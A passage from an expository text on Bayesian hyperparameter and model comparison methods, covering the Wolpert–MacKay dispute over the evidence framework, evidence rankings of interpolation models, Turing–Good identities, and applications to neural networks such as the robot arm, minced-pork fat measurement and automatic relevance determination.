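which averages the fits for all values of α, each weighted by its probability given the data. If P(α | D, H) has a single sharp peak, and the fit hardly changes across the width of that peak, then the fit at the peak is close to the average. On this view the evidence maximum is a shortcut for a calculation that uses the data once. The statistician I. J. Good had defended the same shortcut in the 1960s under the name type II maximum likelihood, and Polson and colleagues accept it as an approximation, though not as a principle in its own right. What remains is to find out how good the approximation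 is.

### Wolpert's objection

Wolpert, then at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that for neural networks nobody needs the approximation, because the average over α and β is a simple integral. He took a prior flat in α itself. With k parameters the Gaussian prior is proportional to α^(k/2) exp(−αE_W), and integrating this over α from zero to infinity gives

P(w) ∝ E_W^−(k/2 + 1)

Integrating the likelihood over β in the same way gives E_D^−(N/2 + 1), and the exact posterior is proportional to the product of the two integrals. This formula holds for every data set and needs no computer search, whereas the evidence procedure has to find new constants for each one.

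It also gives a very different answer. If β is known, only α needs averaging. As the parameters go to zero, E_W goes to zero and the posterior density becomes infinite, so the most probable setting is w = 0 whatever the data. Wolpert called this a silly answer and blamed it on the prior for α, whose total probability is infinite. But w = 0 is the correct maximum for the distributions MacKay had chosen, so Wolpert argued that the evidence procedure's nonzero answer is entirely approximation error. Cutting the prior off at a large α doesn't help much, because the peak stays very close to zero.

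Wolpert also denied that the method could use the data to evaluate different priors. The prior P(w), averaged over α, doesn't depend on the data, so the researcher makes a subjective choice by choosing a prior for α. He proved that this averaged prior cannot be a Gaussian with a single α unless the prior on α allows only that value. The evidence procedure may still get the posterior approximately right, because errors in the prior do no harm at parameter values where the likelihood is negligible.

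Finally, he objected that neither Gull nor MacKay had shown when a sharp peak in the evidence is enough. One sufficient set of conditions also requires the fit to vary slowly with α near the peak and the joint probability of w and α to be negligible away from it. This leads to a test of whether, for every w with appreciable posterior density, the α that maximizes the joint density at that w, α = k/(2E_W), lies inside the evidence peak.

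Heidbreder (1996), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Methods*, the proceedings of a 1993 workshop at Santa Barbara, described the dispute as the workshop's most prominent controversy. In the same volume, Wolpert and Charlie Strauss apply the test to a well-known image reconstruction by Gull and find that the two peaks do not overlap. They also show that, with a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian likelihood, the evidence for α becomes more sharply peaked as the number of dimensions grows, yet the evidence procedure's posterior becomes a worse match for the exact one.

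### MacKay's reply

In *Hyperparameters*, printed in the same volume, MacKay accepts that the averaged posterior is exact. Its value at a single w, however, is of little use in a space of many dimensions. Predictions require a further average over w, which usually means fitting a Gaussian to the posterior. The practical choice is therefore between two Gaussian approximations. The evidence framework integrates over w, maximises over α, and fits a Gaussian at that α. The alternative, which he calls the MAP method (for maximum a posteriori), integrates over α, maximises over w, and fits a Gaussian there.

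With a prior flat in log α, the MAP method's solution satisfies 1/α = Σw²/k, which is the evidence condition with k in place of γ. When the data determine every parameter, γ is close to k and the two methods nearly agree. When many parameters are undetermined, the MAP method counts them all as samples near zero, so it underestimates the prior variance and makes α too large.

In his example, someone measures an unknown property of four widgets, with noise of standard deviation 1, and gets readings of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The true values come from a Gaussian centred on zero whose standard deviation could be anything from 0.1 to 10, with a flat prior on the log scale. Learning that there are four more widgets, which nobody has measured, should not affect the estimates for the first four. The table gives the results for the widget whose reading was 3.2, along with the result of averaging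 exactly over both α and w.

| Method | Four measured widgets | With four more unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framework | α = 0.124, estimate 2.8 ± 0.9 | α = 0.124, estimate 2.8 ± 0.9 |
| MAP method | α = 0.145, estimate 2.8 ± 0.9 | α = 79.2, estimate 0.04 ± 0.11 |
| Exact average | 2.8 ± 1.0 | 2.8 ± 1.0 |

The unmeasured widgets have λ = 0 and add nothing to γ, so they have no effect in the evidence framework. Under the MAP method, they shrink the estimate almost to zero and make the error bar too small. The posterior has a second, lower peak at α = 0.49, where the estimate is 2.1. A search that began at the readings might stop there, but it would still smooth too much. The MAP method can fail in the same way on a neural network with many weights that the data don't determine.

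The cause is that a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density. MacKay considers a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions with standard deviation 1. About 90% of its probability lies in a thin shell at a distance of 31.6 from the centre, although the density at the centre is about 10^217 times higher than in the shell. The centre occupies so little volume that a random sample would almost never come from there. Reducing the standard deviation by 1% moves the shell only 1% closer in but makes the central density some 20,000 times higher. Averaging over α mixes Gaussians of many widths, so the narrowest ones largely determine where the mixture's density peaks, even if they hold very little of its probability. This produces the peak at w = 0 that Wolpert derived.

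MacKay compares fixing α to fixing the energy of a gas in contact with a heat bath. At any temperature, the single most probable microscopic state of the gas is its state of lowest energy, but the gas is almost never in that state. For nearly every measurable purpose, one can treat its energy as fixed at the average value. Fixing α works in the same way because typical parameter settings lie some distance from the peak of the posterior.

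This also explains why the overlap test fails. In the four-direction example, k/(2E_W) at the most probable parameters is 4/5.76, or 0.69, well above the evidence value of 0.485, because those parameters have an unusually small sum of squares. MacKay shows that when α is at its evidence maximum, the average of Σw² over the posterior is exactly k/α. In the example that average is 8.25, and 4/8.25 is 0.485. A typical setting of the parameters thus gives the same α as the evidence, but the critics applied the test at the peak, which gives a different one.

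MacKay's general rule is to integrate over as many variables as possible and maximise over the rest. A model usually has thousands of parameters but only a few constants like α, so it makes sense to integrate over the parameters and maximise over the constants. MacKay (1999) restated this argument in a journal paper, *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters*. Dunlop and Helin (2019), in *Hyperparameter Estimation in Bayesian MAP Estimation*, studied problems in which the unknown is a whole function. They found that constants estimated from the evidence converge to their true values as data accumulate and are more robust to noise than those from MAP estimates.

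### When a single value of α is enough

Wolpert's mathematics is correct, and MacKay does not dispute it. If the goal is the posterior density at each w, the evidence procedure can get it badly wrong, and Wolpert is also right that the averaged prior is chosen without the data. His advice to use the exact formula instead is much less convincing. The formula gives the height of the posterior at each w, but a prediction needs an average over the posterior, and using the highest point instead may cause a far larger error than the one Wolpert wanted to avoid. The two sides were closer on predictions than they seemed. Wolpert and Strauss concede that the evidence procedure can be excellent for averages of low-dimensional quantities, such as a single parameter.

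For linear models with Gaussian noise, MacKay shows that fixing α changes the mean and variance of nearly any prediction by only a small fraction, provided that γ is large and the evidence has one sharp peak. The exception is a prediction that depends on the overall size of the parameters. α controls that size, so fixing it makes the error bars too small. MacKay gives a correction that accounts for the uncertainty in α. For the widget with a reading of 3.2, it raises the error bar from 0.94 to 0.97, and exact averaging gives 0.98. He suggests that γ = 3 is often enough, since α is then known to within a factor of e.

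With fewer determined parameters, the procedure can fail outright. If the three readings in the earlier example of a constant with β = 1 averaged 0.5 instead of 3, the evidence condition would become 1/α = 0.5² − 1/3, which is negative, so no finite α would satisfy it. The evidence would keep rising as α goes to infinity, where the estimate is exactly 0 with an error bar of 0. Three noisy readings can't justify such certainty. If the true constant were zero, this would happen in 68% of experiments, because the average falls within one standard error of zero that often.

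*Bayes and empirical Bayes* (2012) reports the same degeneracy in simple models and advises against maximising over scale constants such as α unless one wants strong shrinkage. A similar problem occurs when choosing which variables to include in a regression, where the constant is the prior probability that any given variable belongs. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) proves that if the model with no variables has the highest evidence, the best value of this constant is 0, and the procedure then gives that model a probability of 1. Full averaging would leave some probability for the other models.

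Averaging over α has a weakness too, because it requires an upper bound on α. As α goes to infinity, the evidence levels off at a small positive value instead of falling to zero, so a prior that is flat in log α without limit puts infinite probability in the tail. For the readings 2, 3 and 4, the exact bound is unimportant, since it would have to exceed 10^10,000 before the tail contained a tenth of the probability. For readings that average 0.5, the evidence has no peak, and the result depends on the bound.

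Results for large data sets support fixing the constants at the values that maximise the evidence instead of averaging over them. Rousseau and Szabo (2015), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood*, show that the posterior approaches the truth at the same rate either way. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, prove that the chosen constant converges to the one whose prior gives the highest density to the true parameters. If a true parameter is exactly zero and has its own prior width, that width goes to zero and the prior becomes a spike at zero. This matters most for methods that give every weight its own α, because a single α shared by many parameters produces a spike only if all of them are zero.

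Polson and colleagues report that using a single value of α is close to full averaging when many groups share a prior, but with few groups it can be inaccurate and give intervals that are much too narrow. In MacKay's models each determined parameter corresponds to a group. They add that modern methods have made full averaging so fast that there is less reason to avoid it. This is easy to accept for interpolation with fixed basis functions, because once one has the eigenvalues, a fit at another value of α takes very little computation. One can therefore calculate the evidence at several dozen values and weight the predictions accordingly. MacKay recommends keeping α as an explicit variable and integrating over it last if γ is too small. In a neural network each new value of α requires further training, so using a single value saves much more computation.

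## Comparing polynomials, splines and other interpolation models

At the third level of inference, MacKay ranks models by their evidence. He did this for data set X, the 37 points used above, and for data set Y, which comes from a much smoother curve without X's abrupt changes of slope. He calculated each model's evidence as described above, integrating over α but fixing β at its true value.

### The candidate models

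Legendre polynomials are polynomials of increasing degree that are orthogonal on the interval containing the data. For the radial basis functions, MacKay tried a Gaussian and a Cauchy function, 1/(1 + x²), which has longer tails. Their width r is an additional constant, which he set to its most probable value and penalized with its own Occam factor. Hermite functions are polynomials multiplied by a bell curve, so they fall to zero on both sides. The last family is neural networks with one hidden layer.

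The splines are sums of sine and cosine waves. A wave of frequency h with coefficient w adds ½h^p w² to the regulariser, so the penalty rises with frequency, and rises faster when p is larger. With p = 2, the regulariser penalises the curve's squared slope, and p = 4 gives the cubic spline. At p = 2, the penalty is 100 times as large for a wave of frequency 10 as for a wave of frequency 1 with the same coefficient, and at p = 6 it is a million times as large.

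Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor*, worked out what curves to expect from each exponent when the number of waves is very large. An exponent of 2 gives continuous curves that are jagged everywhere, like the path of a particle in Brownian motion. An exponent of 3 is on the borderline of smoothness, and anything higher gives smooth curves. They also fitted the model to 24 noisy points from a step function, and the evidence was highest at an exponent of about 3.

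The bump models can be rewritten in terms of the same waves. At high frequencies, the penalty on a wave grows as a power of frequency for splines, exponentially for Cauchy bumps, and faster still for Gaussian bumps. Of the three, Gaussian bumps therefore correspond to the strongest expectation of smoothness.

### The evidence for each model

The table gives the natural logarithm of the evidence for the best member of each family.

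| Model | Data set X | Data set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre polynomials | −47 (38 coefficients) | 23.8 (11 coefficients) |
| Gaussian bumps | −28.8 ± 1.0 | 27.1 ± 1.0 |
| Cauchy bumps | −18.9 ± 1.0 | 25.7 ± 1.0 |
| Splines, p = 2 | −9.5 | 8.2 |
| Splines, p = 3 | −5.6 | 19.8 |
| Splines, p = 4 (cubic) | −13.2 | 22.1 |
| Splines, p = 5 | −24.9 | 21.8 |
| Splines, p = 6 | −35.8 | 20.4 |
| Hermite functions | −66 (18 coefficients) | 42.2 (3 coefficients) |
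| Neural networks | −12.6 (8 hidden units) | 25.7 (6 hidden units) |

Only differences within a column mean anything. A difference of d nats corresponds to odds of e^d to 1.

On X, splines with p = 3 have the highest evidence. They beat splines with p = 2 by 3.9 nats, or about 50 to 1, the 8-unit network by about 1,100 to 1, the cubic spline by about 2,000 to 1, and the polynomials by about 10^18 to 1. With equal prior probabilities for all ten families, p = 3 has a posterior probability of about 98%, and p = 2 has nearly all the rest. The cubic spline is the standard choice in much practical work, but its prior favours curves that are too smooth for this data set. The Gaussian bumps do worse than the Cauchy bumps for the same reason. Ranking the splines by test error on 90 further points gives a similar order.

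On Y, the best exponent rises to 4 or 5, as expected for a smoother curve. The choice of exponent also matters less, since going from p = 3 to p = 6 changes the log evidence by at most 2.3 nats (a factor of 10) on Y, compared with 30 nats on X. Smooth data rule out jagged curves, but a few dozen noisy points give little information about exactly how smooth the true curve is.

Hermite functions have the lowest evidence of any family on data set X but the highest on Y. Their log evidence on Y is 15.1 nats above that of Gaussian bumps, the next best family, which gives odds of about 3.6 million to 1. The log evidence for the bumps is uncertain by 1 nat, so the odds lie between 1.3 million and 10 million to 1. MacKay generated Y from a Hermite function with three coefficients, 1.1(1 − x + 2x²)exp(−x²/2), and the evidence was highest at three coefficients.

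This is a good test of the method, but an easy one, since MacKay knew which family to include. A researcher who had not thought of Hermite functions would have ranked Gaussian bumps first, only 1.4 nats ahead of Cauchy bumps and neural networks and 5 nats ahead of cubic splines. The researcher could not have told from those numbers that a model a million times more probable was missing from the list.

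The neural networks do fairly well on both data sets. On X they need 25 parameters, while the splines have more than 80 coefficients. The evidence for the networks is less certain, however, because the Gaussian approximation is exact only for the other families. The networks' lead of 0.6 nats over cubic splines on X is too small to rely on.

### The Occam hill

MacKay plotted the evidence for Legendre polynomials against the number of coefficients, k. The curve rises steeply to a maximum and then falls gently. He calls this shape the Occam hill.

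The evidence rises steeply with the number of terms while the polynomial is too simple to follow the data, because the penalty for a bad fit is proportional to the number of data points. If leaving out a term causes an error as large as the noise at each of 37 points, the log likelihood falls by about ½ × 37, or 18.5 nats. Once the fit is good, the evidence falls gently, because each unnecessary coefficient only adds to the Occam penalty, which grows roughly as k log N for k coefficients and N data points. At the rate used in BIC, one unnecessary coefficient lowers the log evidence by ½ log 37, or 1.8 nats, so one missing term can lower it as much as ten unnecessary ones. The evidence for the radial basis function models doesn't decline in this way, because adding basis functions of the same width hardly expands the set of curves the model can produce.

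The slope on the right also depends on which polynomials are used as basis functions. MacKay tried other sets, including Hermite polynomials without the bell-curve factor, and found much larger Occam penalties and much lower evidence. Every complete set of polynomials up to a given degree can produce the same curves, so the difference comes only from the prior. A Gaussian prior of equal width on every coefficient favours different curves depending on which polynomials the coefficients multiply. MacKay takes a penalty that grows quickly with extra parameters as a sign that the family is poorly matched to the problem.

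The best polynomial for X had 38 coefficients, one more than it needs to pass through all 37 data points exactly. The evidence does not simply pick k = N, since the best polynomial for Y had only 11 coefficients. MacKay attributes the large number for X to polynomials being a very poor model of it. Each polynomial term extends over the whole interval, so reproducing a sharp corner in one place takes many terms that cancel each other elsewhere. Each further term keeps improving the fit until there are about as many terms as points.

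A researcher who had tried only polynomials could have taken it as a warning that the best one needed as many coefficients as there were readings, because such a model has found no pattern simpler than the data. They could not have seen the problem from the log evidence of −47 alone.

### Why a false model cannot win on average

Even if one of the candidate models generated the data, the evidence from a single data set can favour a different one, because noise sometimes makes a false model look better. MacKay shows that this cannot happen on average over data sets.

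Let H₁ be the true model and H₂ any other fixed model, and write p for P(D | H₁) and q for P(D | H₂). The difference in log evidence is log(p/q). The data come from H₁, so each data set occurs with probability p, and the average difference is

∫ p log(p/q) dD

This quantity is never negative, a result known as Gibbs' inequality. The proof uses the fact that log z is at most z − 1 for any positive z. Setting z = q/p gives

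∫ p log(q/p) dD ≤ ∫ p (q/p − 1) dD = ∫ q dD − ∫ p dD = 1 − 1 = 0

Reversing the sign gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if p and q are the same for every data set, meaning the models make identical predictions. The number of parameters in each model makes no difference, because the evidence is already an average over those parameters. MacKay compares the result to betting, where it is unwise to bet at odds that differ from the true ones.

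The result is older than MacKay's paper, and Good credits it to Alan Turing in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*. Good also notes that if H₁ is true, the probability that the evidence favours H₂ by a factor of g or more is at most 1/g. So if Gaussian bumps had generated Y, the probability of the evidence favouring Hermite functions by 3.6 million to 1 or more would be at most 1 in 3.6 million.

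The proof requires the competing model to be fixed before the data arrive. The "Sure Thing" hypothesis always has more evidence than the truth, but the proof does not cover it because it is a different hypothesis for each data set. Trying many false models and keeping the best weakens the guarantee less, and MacKay did something like this when he chose the best k in each family. With a hundred false candidates, Good's bound becomes 100/g, which for Y would still be only one in 36,000.

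The theorem also requires the true model to be among the candidates. The true curve behind X has corners, which no finite polynomial, sum of Gaussian bumps or network of smooth hidden units can reproduce exactly. The evidence can still rank these families, but the theorem does not guarantee that any of them is right.

Finally, the average is over data sets whose parameters are drawn from the true model's prior. This assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, because the modeller chooses the prior and the real parameters may not follow it.

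### Skilling's counterexample

Skilling (1991), in *On Parameter Estimation and Quantified Maxent*, reported a case that seemed to contradict the theorem. He compared parameter estimation, which assumes a known form for the signal and fits a few constants, with free-form reconstruction, which estimates the whole signal under an entropy prior. In his example, the evidence favoured the free-form model, and he suggested that this might hold more generally. According to MacKay, the free-form model had more evidence on some of the data sets than the model that generated them.

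MacKay accepts the example but not the generalisation, since the theorem rules out a systematic effect. He presumes that the parameter values Skilling used to generate the data were not typical of the prior used to calculate the evidence. In that case the evidence can favour a false model when data are scarce, though more data will usually correct this.

The earlier example of 25 measurements shows how this happens. Suppose the true value is 0.3. Model 0, which fixes the value at exactly 0, is then false, and model 1 is true in the sense that its range of −10 to 10 includes 0.3. But model 1 assigned only a 3% probability to values within 0.3 of zero. On average, the log evidence favours model 0 by about 2 nats (8 to 1) with 25 measurements, but favours model 1 by about 7 nats (1,000 to 1) with 250.

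MacKay did not recalculate Skilling's example, so his explanation of it remains a conjecture, though a plausible one, because an atypical parameter value is enough to produce the effect. It also limits what the theorem can guarantee when the data set is small and the prior is carelessly chosen. Data set Y did not test this limit, because its three coefficients, 1.1, −1.1 and 2.2, are of similar size, as expected under a Gaussian prior with a single α.

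### Checking a program that calculates the evidence

The theorem also provides a test for software. The programmer draws parameters from the prior of H₁, generates artificial data with them, and calculates the evidence for both H₁ and H₂. After repeating this many times, the programmer does the same with data from H₂. If the program favours the false model on average in either case, it contains an error. The theorem's premise about the prior holds automatically, because the programmer draws the parameters from that prior.

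A program can pass this test and still be wrong. In the example with 25 measurements, when the data come from model 0, its log evidence should exceed that of model 1 by 3.2 nats on average. A program that failed to divide by the prior width of 20 would add 3.0 nats to the log evidence for model 1. Model 0 would still be ahead by 0.2 nats on average, so the test would not reveal the error.

Good's list contains a more exact test, also due to Turing. The average of the evidence ratio itself, false model over true, is always 1, because

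∫ p (q/p) dD = ∫ q dD = 1

This is consistent with Gibbs' inequality because the ratio is usually small, and a few data sets with very large ratios bring the average up to 1. The program with the missing factor would multiply every ratio by 20, or divide it by 20 if the data came from model 1, and either error would be easy to see.

If one simulates data from model 0, nearly all of the average comes from rare data sets with large ratios, whose means lie many standard errors from zero. In a million simulated data sets, the most extreme mean would be only about 5 standard errors from zero and the average ratio would be about 0.1, so a correct program would seem to fail. Simulating from model 1 works much better here because the ratio of model 0 to model 1 never exceeds about 40. With 10,000 data sets, the average is accurate to about 0.05.

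Okada (2026), in *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*, proposes using square roots to avoid the problem. Let B be the evidence ratio of H₁ to H₂. The average of √B over data from H₂ equals the average of 1/√B over data from H₁, an identity that Good had already given as an example. Okada proves that these two quantities have the same variance, which never exceeds 1 for any pair of models, and that for any other power, some valid pairs of models give an infinite variance on at least one side. In the example, both averages are 0.224, and a simulation from either model gives this figure. If the factor of 20 were left out, one average would be about 1.0 and the other 0.05.

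## Extending the method to neural networks

MacKay's exact results for curves depend on M being quadratic in the parameters, with a single minimum. In a neural network, which also learns its basis functions, M is no longer quadratic and usually has many minima. Training runs that start from different random weights tend to end at different minima, with different fits to the same data.

### Many minima and their copies

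Some of these minima are harmless duplicates. MacKay's hidden units apply the tanh function, for which tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Reversing the sign of every weight and offset that feeds a hidden unit therefore reverses the sign of the unit's output. Reversing the signs of the weights that lead out of the unit cancels this change, so the network computes the same function. H hidden units allow 2^H combinations of signs and can be reordered in H! ways, so every minimum belongs to a set of H! × 2^H minima with the same error and predictions. The set has 46,080 members for 6 hidden units and about 2 × 10^12 for 12.

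Since these minima all have the same shape, the evidence can be calculated around one of them and multiplied by the number of minima. This adds log H! + H log 2 to the log evidence, or 10.7 nats for 6 hidden units and 28.3 for 12. Omitting this term would understate the evidence for the larger network, relative to the smaller, by a factor of about forty million.

Minima that are not copies of one another are harder to deal with. They correspond to different functions, and each contributes to the evidence for an architecture, which is an integral over all its weights. No search is guaranteed to find them all.

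### Ranking one solution at a time

MacKay therefore compares trained solutions instead of whole architectures. Training leads to one minimum, w_MP. He fits a Gaussian to the posterior there, using the Hessian A, and calculates how much probability lies around that minimum:

log evidence ≈ −αE_W − βE_D − ½ log det A + (k/2) log α + (N/2) log(β/2π) + log(H! 2^H)

Apart from the last term, this is the formula for interpolation models. N is the number of target values, so an example with two outputs adds two to N. The re-estimation rules adjust α and β during training, so each solution ends up with its own values. As before, uncertainty in α and β contributes small Occam factors. The formula can rank two solutions of the same network, as well as solutions from networks of different sizes.

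Suppose two minima of a 50-parameter network have the same M, but the posterior around one is 20% narrower in every direction. The log evidence for the narrower one is lower by 50 × log(1/0.8), or about 11 nats, so the wider one is about 70,000 times more probable.

Ranking solutions individually can mislead because it leaves out the combined probability of similar solutions. If a hundred narrow minima gave nearly the same function, they might together hold more probability than one wide minimum.

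### Why the full Hessian is necessary

The Hessian has k² entries, one for each pair of parameters. MacKay rejected the shortcut of keeping only the k diagonal entries, which measure how M curves when one parameter changes by itself, because the weights of a network are strongly correlated in the posterior. For example, a hidden unit's offset can compensate for a change in its input weight. Doubling the input weight and halving the output weight also hardly alters the function if the unit works in the nearly straight part of its S-curve.

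Suppose two parameters have a Hessian with 100 in both diagonal entries and 99 in the other two. The data determine the sum of the parameters precisely but their difference only loosely. The correct error bar on each parameter is 0.71, but the diagonal alone gives 0.1. The determinant is 199 and the product of the diagonal entries is 10,000, so the diagonal approximation understates the log evidence by 2 nats. It never overstates the log evidence, because the product of the diagonal entries of a Hessian at a minimum is at least as large as the determinant. The size of the error depends on how correlated the weights are, which varies between solutions, so the error does not cancel when solutions are compared.

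Storing the full Hessian takes memory proportional to k², where k is the number of parameters, and inverting it or finding its determinant takes time proportional to k³. With a hundred parameters, k³ is a million, but with a million parameters it is 10^18, which is why later researchers have relied on approximate Hessians.

The Gaussian approximation is the other weak point. MacKay saw it break down when there were fewer than about 3 data points per parameter. The 8-unit network he fitted to data set X had only about half that many.

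### The robot arm

MacKay's main test was a simulated arm with two joints. The inputs are the joint angles x₁ and x₂, and the outputs are the coordinates of the hand:

y₁ = 2.0 cos(x₁) + 1.3 cos(x₁ + x₂)

y₂ = 2.0 sin(x₁) + 1.3 sin(x₁ + x₂)

The two segments of the arm have lengths 2.0 and 1.3. The training set had 200 examples, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on each coordinate. The first angle came from two ranges, −1.932 to −0.453 and 0.453 to 1.932, so no training examples came from the strip between them.

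A network with H hidden units has 5H + 2 parameters on this problem. MacKay trained about a hundred networks with 6 to 20 hidden units, or 32 to 102 parameters. The 200 examples contain 400 target values, so even the largest network had nearly 4 target values per parameter, just inside the limit he had found. The evidence was highest for networks with 10 to 12 hidden units and lower for smaller and larger ones, as with the polynomials.

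The evidence did not match the test error as closely. Networks with high evidence generally predicted well, but some with far lower evidence did at least as well on the test set.

### Three kinds of weight, three prior widths

MacKay took the mismatch as a sign of a bad assumption in the model, which he traced to the prior. He had used ordinary weight decay, with a single α for all the weights and offsets in the network. This assumes they are all likely to be about the same size, and there is no reason to expect that.

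A change of units shows the problem with using a single α. Suppose someone records the hand's position in units 100 times smaller, so every output value becomes 100 times larger. To compute the same function, the network needs output weights 100 times larger but the same input weights. The penalty then comes almost entirely from the output weights, and training produces a different function even though only the units have changed. If the output weights have their own constant, it can fall by a factor of 10,000, and the fit stays the same.

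MacKay divided the parameters into three groups, each with its own α: the weights from inputs to hidden units, the offsets of the hidden units, and the weights and offsets of the outputs. The re-estimation rule works as before, with each group's γ and sum of squares in place of the totals. The new prior raised the evidence of some solutions by many orders of magnitude, and the evidence now correlated closely with the test error. MacKay concluded that the two correlate well when the model suits the problem, and that a poor correlation helps to detect bad assumptions.

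The improved correlation is weaker support than it looks, because MacKay had used the test errors to find the fault and then checked the repair on the same problem. The rise in evidence does not have this problem, because the evidence is computed from the training data alone. Anyone who tried three constants would have seen the rise without a test set, but they would have had to think of trying them, and the evidence under the first prior did not show what was wrong.

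### Checking the answer by sampling

Radford Neal, a computer scientist at Toronto, worked on the robot arm problem without the Gaussian approximation. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* describes how to draw a sample of networks from the posterior itself and average their predictions. Neal's method, hybrid Monte Carlo, treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is M. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for 1,000 small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated motion. Over many pushes, the ball visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

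Neal used a network with 16 hidden units and MacKay's three groups of weights, and let the width of each group's prior vary along with the weights. A run consisted of 500 iterations and took about four hours. He discarded the first 250 networks, because the simulation had not yet settled into its typical range, and averaged the outputs of the rest.

| Method | Squared test error |
|---|---|
| MacKay's network with the highest evidence | 0.00573 |
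| Neal's average over sampled networks | 0.00559 |
| Average error of a perfect predictor, from noise alone | 0.00500 |

Neal's error was slightly lower than any he got by conventional training and about 2.5% lower than MacKay's, so the Gaussian approximation lost little accuracy on this problem.

Neal's conventional runs also tested the choice of α. Without weight decay, the test error fell and then rose during training, so choosing when to stop would have required a validation set. Neal then repeated the conventional training with weight decay constants from his Bayesian runs, and early stopping was no longer necessary. The Bayesian runs had set those constants using only the training data.

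### The Occam hill with better arithmetic

Neal deliberately used 16 hidden units, more than the 10 to 12 that had the highest evidence in MacKay's work. He later argued, in work that became the book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), that a Bayesian has no reason to limit the number of parameters except the computation required, and that extra hidden units do no harm if the prior describes sensible functions. A peak in the evidence at 12 hidden units seems to contradict this.

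Barber and Bishop, in *Bayesian Model Comparison by Monte Carlo Chaining*, recalculated the evidence on MacKay's training data by sampling. They began with the prior alone, whose total probability is known, and gradually increased the influence of the data over 18 settings. At each setting, they used a sample of networks to estimate the ratio of the evidence to its value at the previous setting, then multiplied the ratios to get the evidence for the network. A complete chain for a network with 24 hidden units took 48 hours.

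Neither the evidence from this calculation nor accuracy on 1,000 new test points declined as the number of hidden units grew. A network with 64 hidden units had 322 parameters for 400 target values, and its test error was only 11% above the minimum that the noise allows. When Barber and Bishop used the Gaussian approximation instead, the evidence followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling, with a peak at about 12 hidden units.

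An error in the formula may have exaggerated the hill in the evidence. The printed correction for symmetric copies is log h! + 2 log h, where h is the number of hidden units, but the second term, which accounts for sign changes, should be h log 2. If the program used the printed version, the decline in log evidence from 12 to 24 hidden units would be about 7 nats too steep. The test error does not depend on this formula, and it was also lowest near 12 hidden units for networks trained with the Gaussian approximation.

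The approximate evidence was therefore a poor guide to the architecture but a good guide to how the trained networks performed. Large networks are good models of the robot arm, but the Gaussian approximation handled them badly, so a researcher who relied on it did best with about 12 hidden units. The result also depends on the prior. Barber and Bishop followed Neal in using a prior that makes smaller output weights more likely in networks with more hidden units, so adding units hardly changes the kind of function the network is likely to produce. The evidence for MacKay's radial basis function models had likewise not declined as he added more functions.

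### Measuring the fat in minced pork

In *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, Hans Henrik Thodberg of the Danish Meat Research Institute used the framework on real measurements, to determine the fat content of minced pork from the near-infrared light that passes through it. The instrument records 100 wavelengths, which Thodberg reduced to the ten combinations that vary most between samples. He trained networks with 1 to 8 hidden units, using three α's. One of these controlled direct connections from the inputs to the output, which MacKay's robot-arm networks lacked. Networks with higher evidence generally had lower test error.

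Several networks had nearly the highest evidence but made different predictions. In principle, one should average their predictions, weighting each network by its evidence. Thodberg pointed out that the Gaussian approximation makes the log evidence uncertain. Because the weighting depends exponentially on the log evidence, an error of 5 nats changes a network's weight in the average by a factor of about 150. He instead gave equal weight to every network whose evidence was within the margin of error of the best, which produced a committee of 12 networks, each with 3 hidden units.

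The committee's test error was 6% lower than the average of its members and 21% lower than the error of networks trained with early stopping. An average member's error was therefore about 16% lower than with early stopping, so most of the gain came from the Bayesian training and the rest from averaging. The committee also has more evidence than a single member, because its 12 minima are distinct and their probabilities add. This raises the log evidence by log 12, or 2.5 nats, which partly makes up for ranking solutions one at a time.

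Thodberg also extended the evidence to pruning, which means removing connections from a trained network. Removing a weight saves its Occam penalty, so pruned networks would seem to have an advantage. But the researcher used the data to decide which connections to remove, and that choice needs a penalty too. If there are m possible connections and a fraction φ of them remains, the penalty is

log Occam factor = m [φ log φ + (1 − φ) log(1 − φ)]

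This is the length, in nats, of a message that specifies which connections remain. With 10 inputs and 6 hidden units there are 60 input connections, and the message is 34 nats long if a quarter of them are removed. Pruning is then worthwhile only if the rest of the log evidence improves by more than 2.2 nats for each connection removed. When Thodberg pruned networks with 6 hidden units on the meat data, the evidence fell slightly and the test error got slightly worse. On artificial data from a network that lacked many connections, the evidence was correctly higher for the pruned networks.

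### One regularising constant for each input

Pruning makes a yes-or-no decision about each connection. Automatic relevance determination, or ARD, which MacKay and Neal developed, makes a gradual decision about each input. It takes the idea of separate prior widths further, giving every input its own α to control the weights from that input to all the hidden units. Two more constants control the hidden units' offsets and the weights to the outputs. The rule for each group c of k_c parameters is

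1/α_c = Σ w² / γ_c, where γ_c = k_c − α_c Trace_c(A⁻¹)

and the sum and the trace run over that group only. If an input has nothing to do with the output, its weights should stay small, so α_c rises, which makes the weights smaller still.

Irrelevant inputs make predictions worse because any finite data set contains chance correlations, and a network with a single α will fit some of them. In ordinary linear regression, 50 irrelevant inputs with 1,000 data points raise the average squared prediction error by about 5%, and the increase is larger with more irrelevant inputs or less data.

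ARD became known through a contest run by a society of American heating and refrigeration engineers between December 1992 and April 1993, which drew about 150 entrants. In Part A, entrants received four months of hourly weather readings from a building and records of its electricity, cooling water and heating water use, and had to predict all three kinds of use over the next 54 days. In Part B, a smaller problem, they had to estimate the readings of a solar sensor that tracked the sun from those of four fixed sensors. MacKay describes the winning entry in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*.

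MacKay did not know which inputs mattered, so he included many: current readings, moving averages over periods from 2.5 to 144 hours, and several encodings of the hour, week and season. Training on part A adjusted 28 constants at once and took about a day per network. A grid search with ten values for each constant would have needed 10^28 training runs.

The table shows the contest's error measure, the root mean square error as a percentage of the average value. For the third column, MacKay trained the final networks further with the usual three constants.

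| Target | MacKay's entry, with ARD | Same networks, ARD off | Second-placed entrant | Median entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
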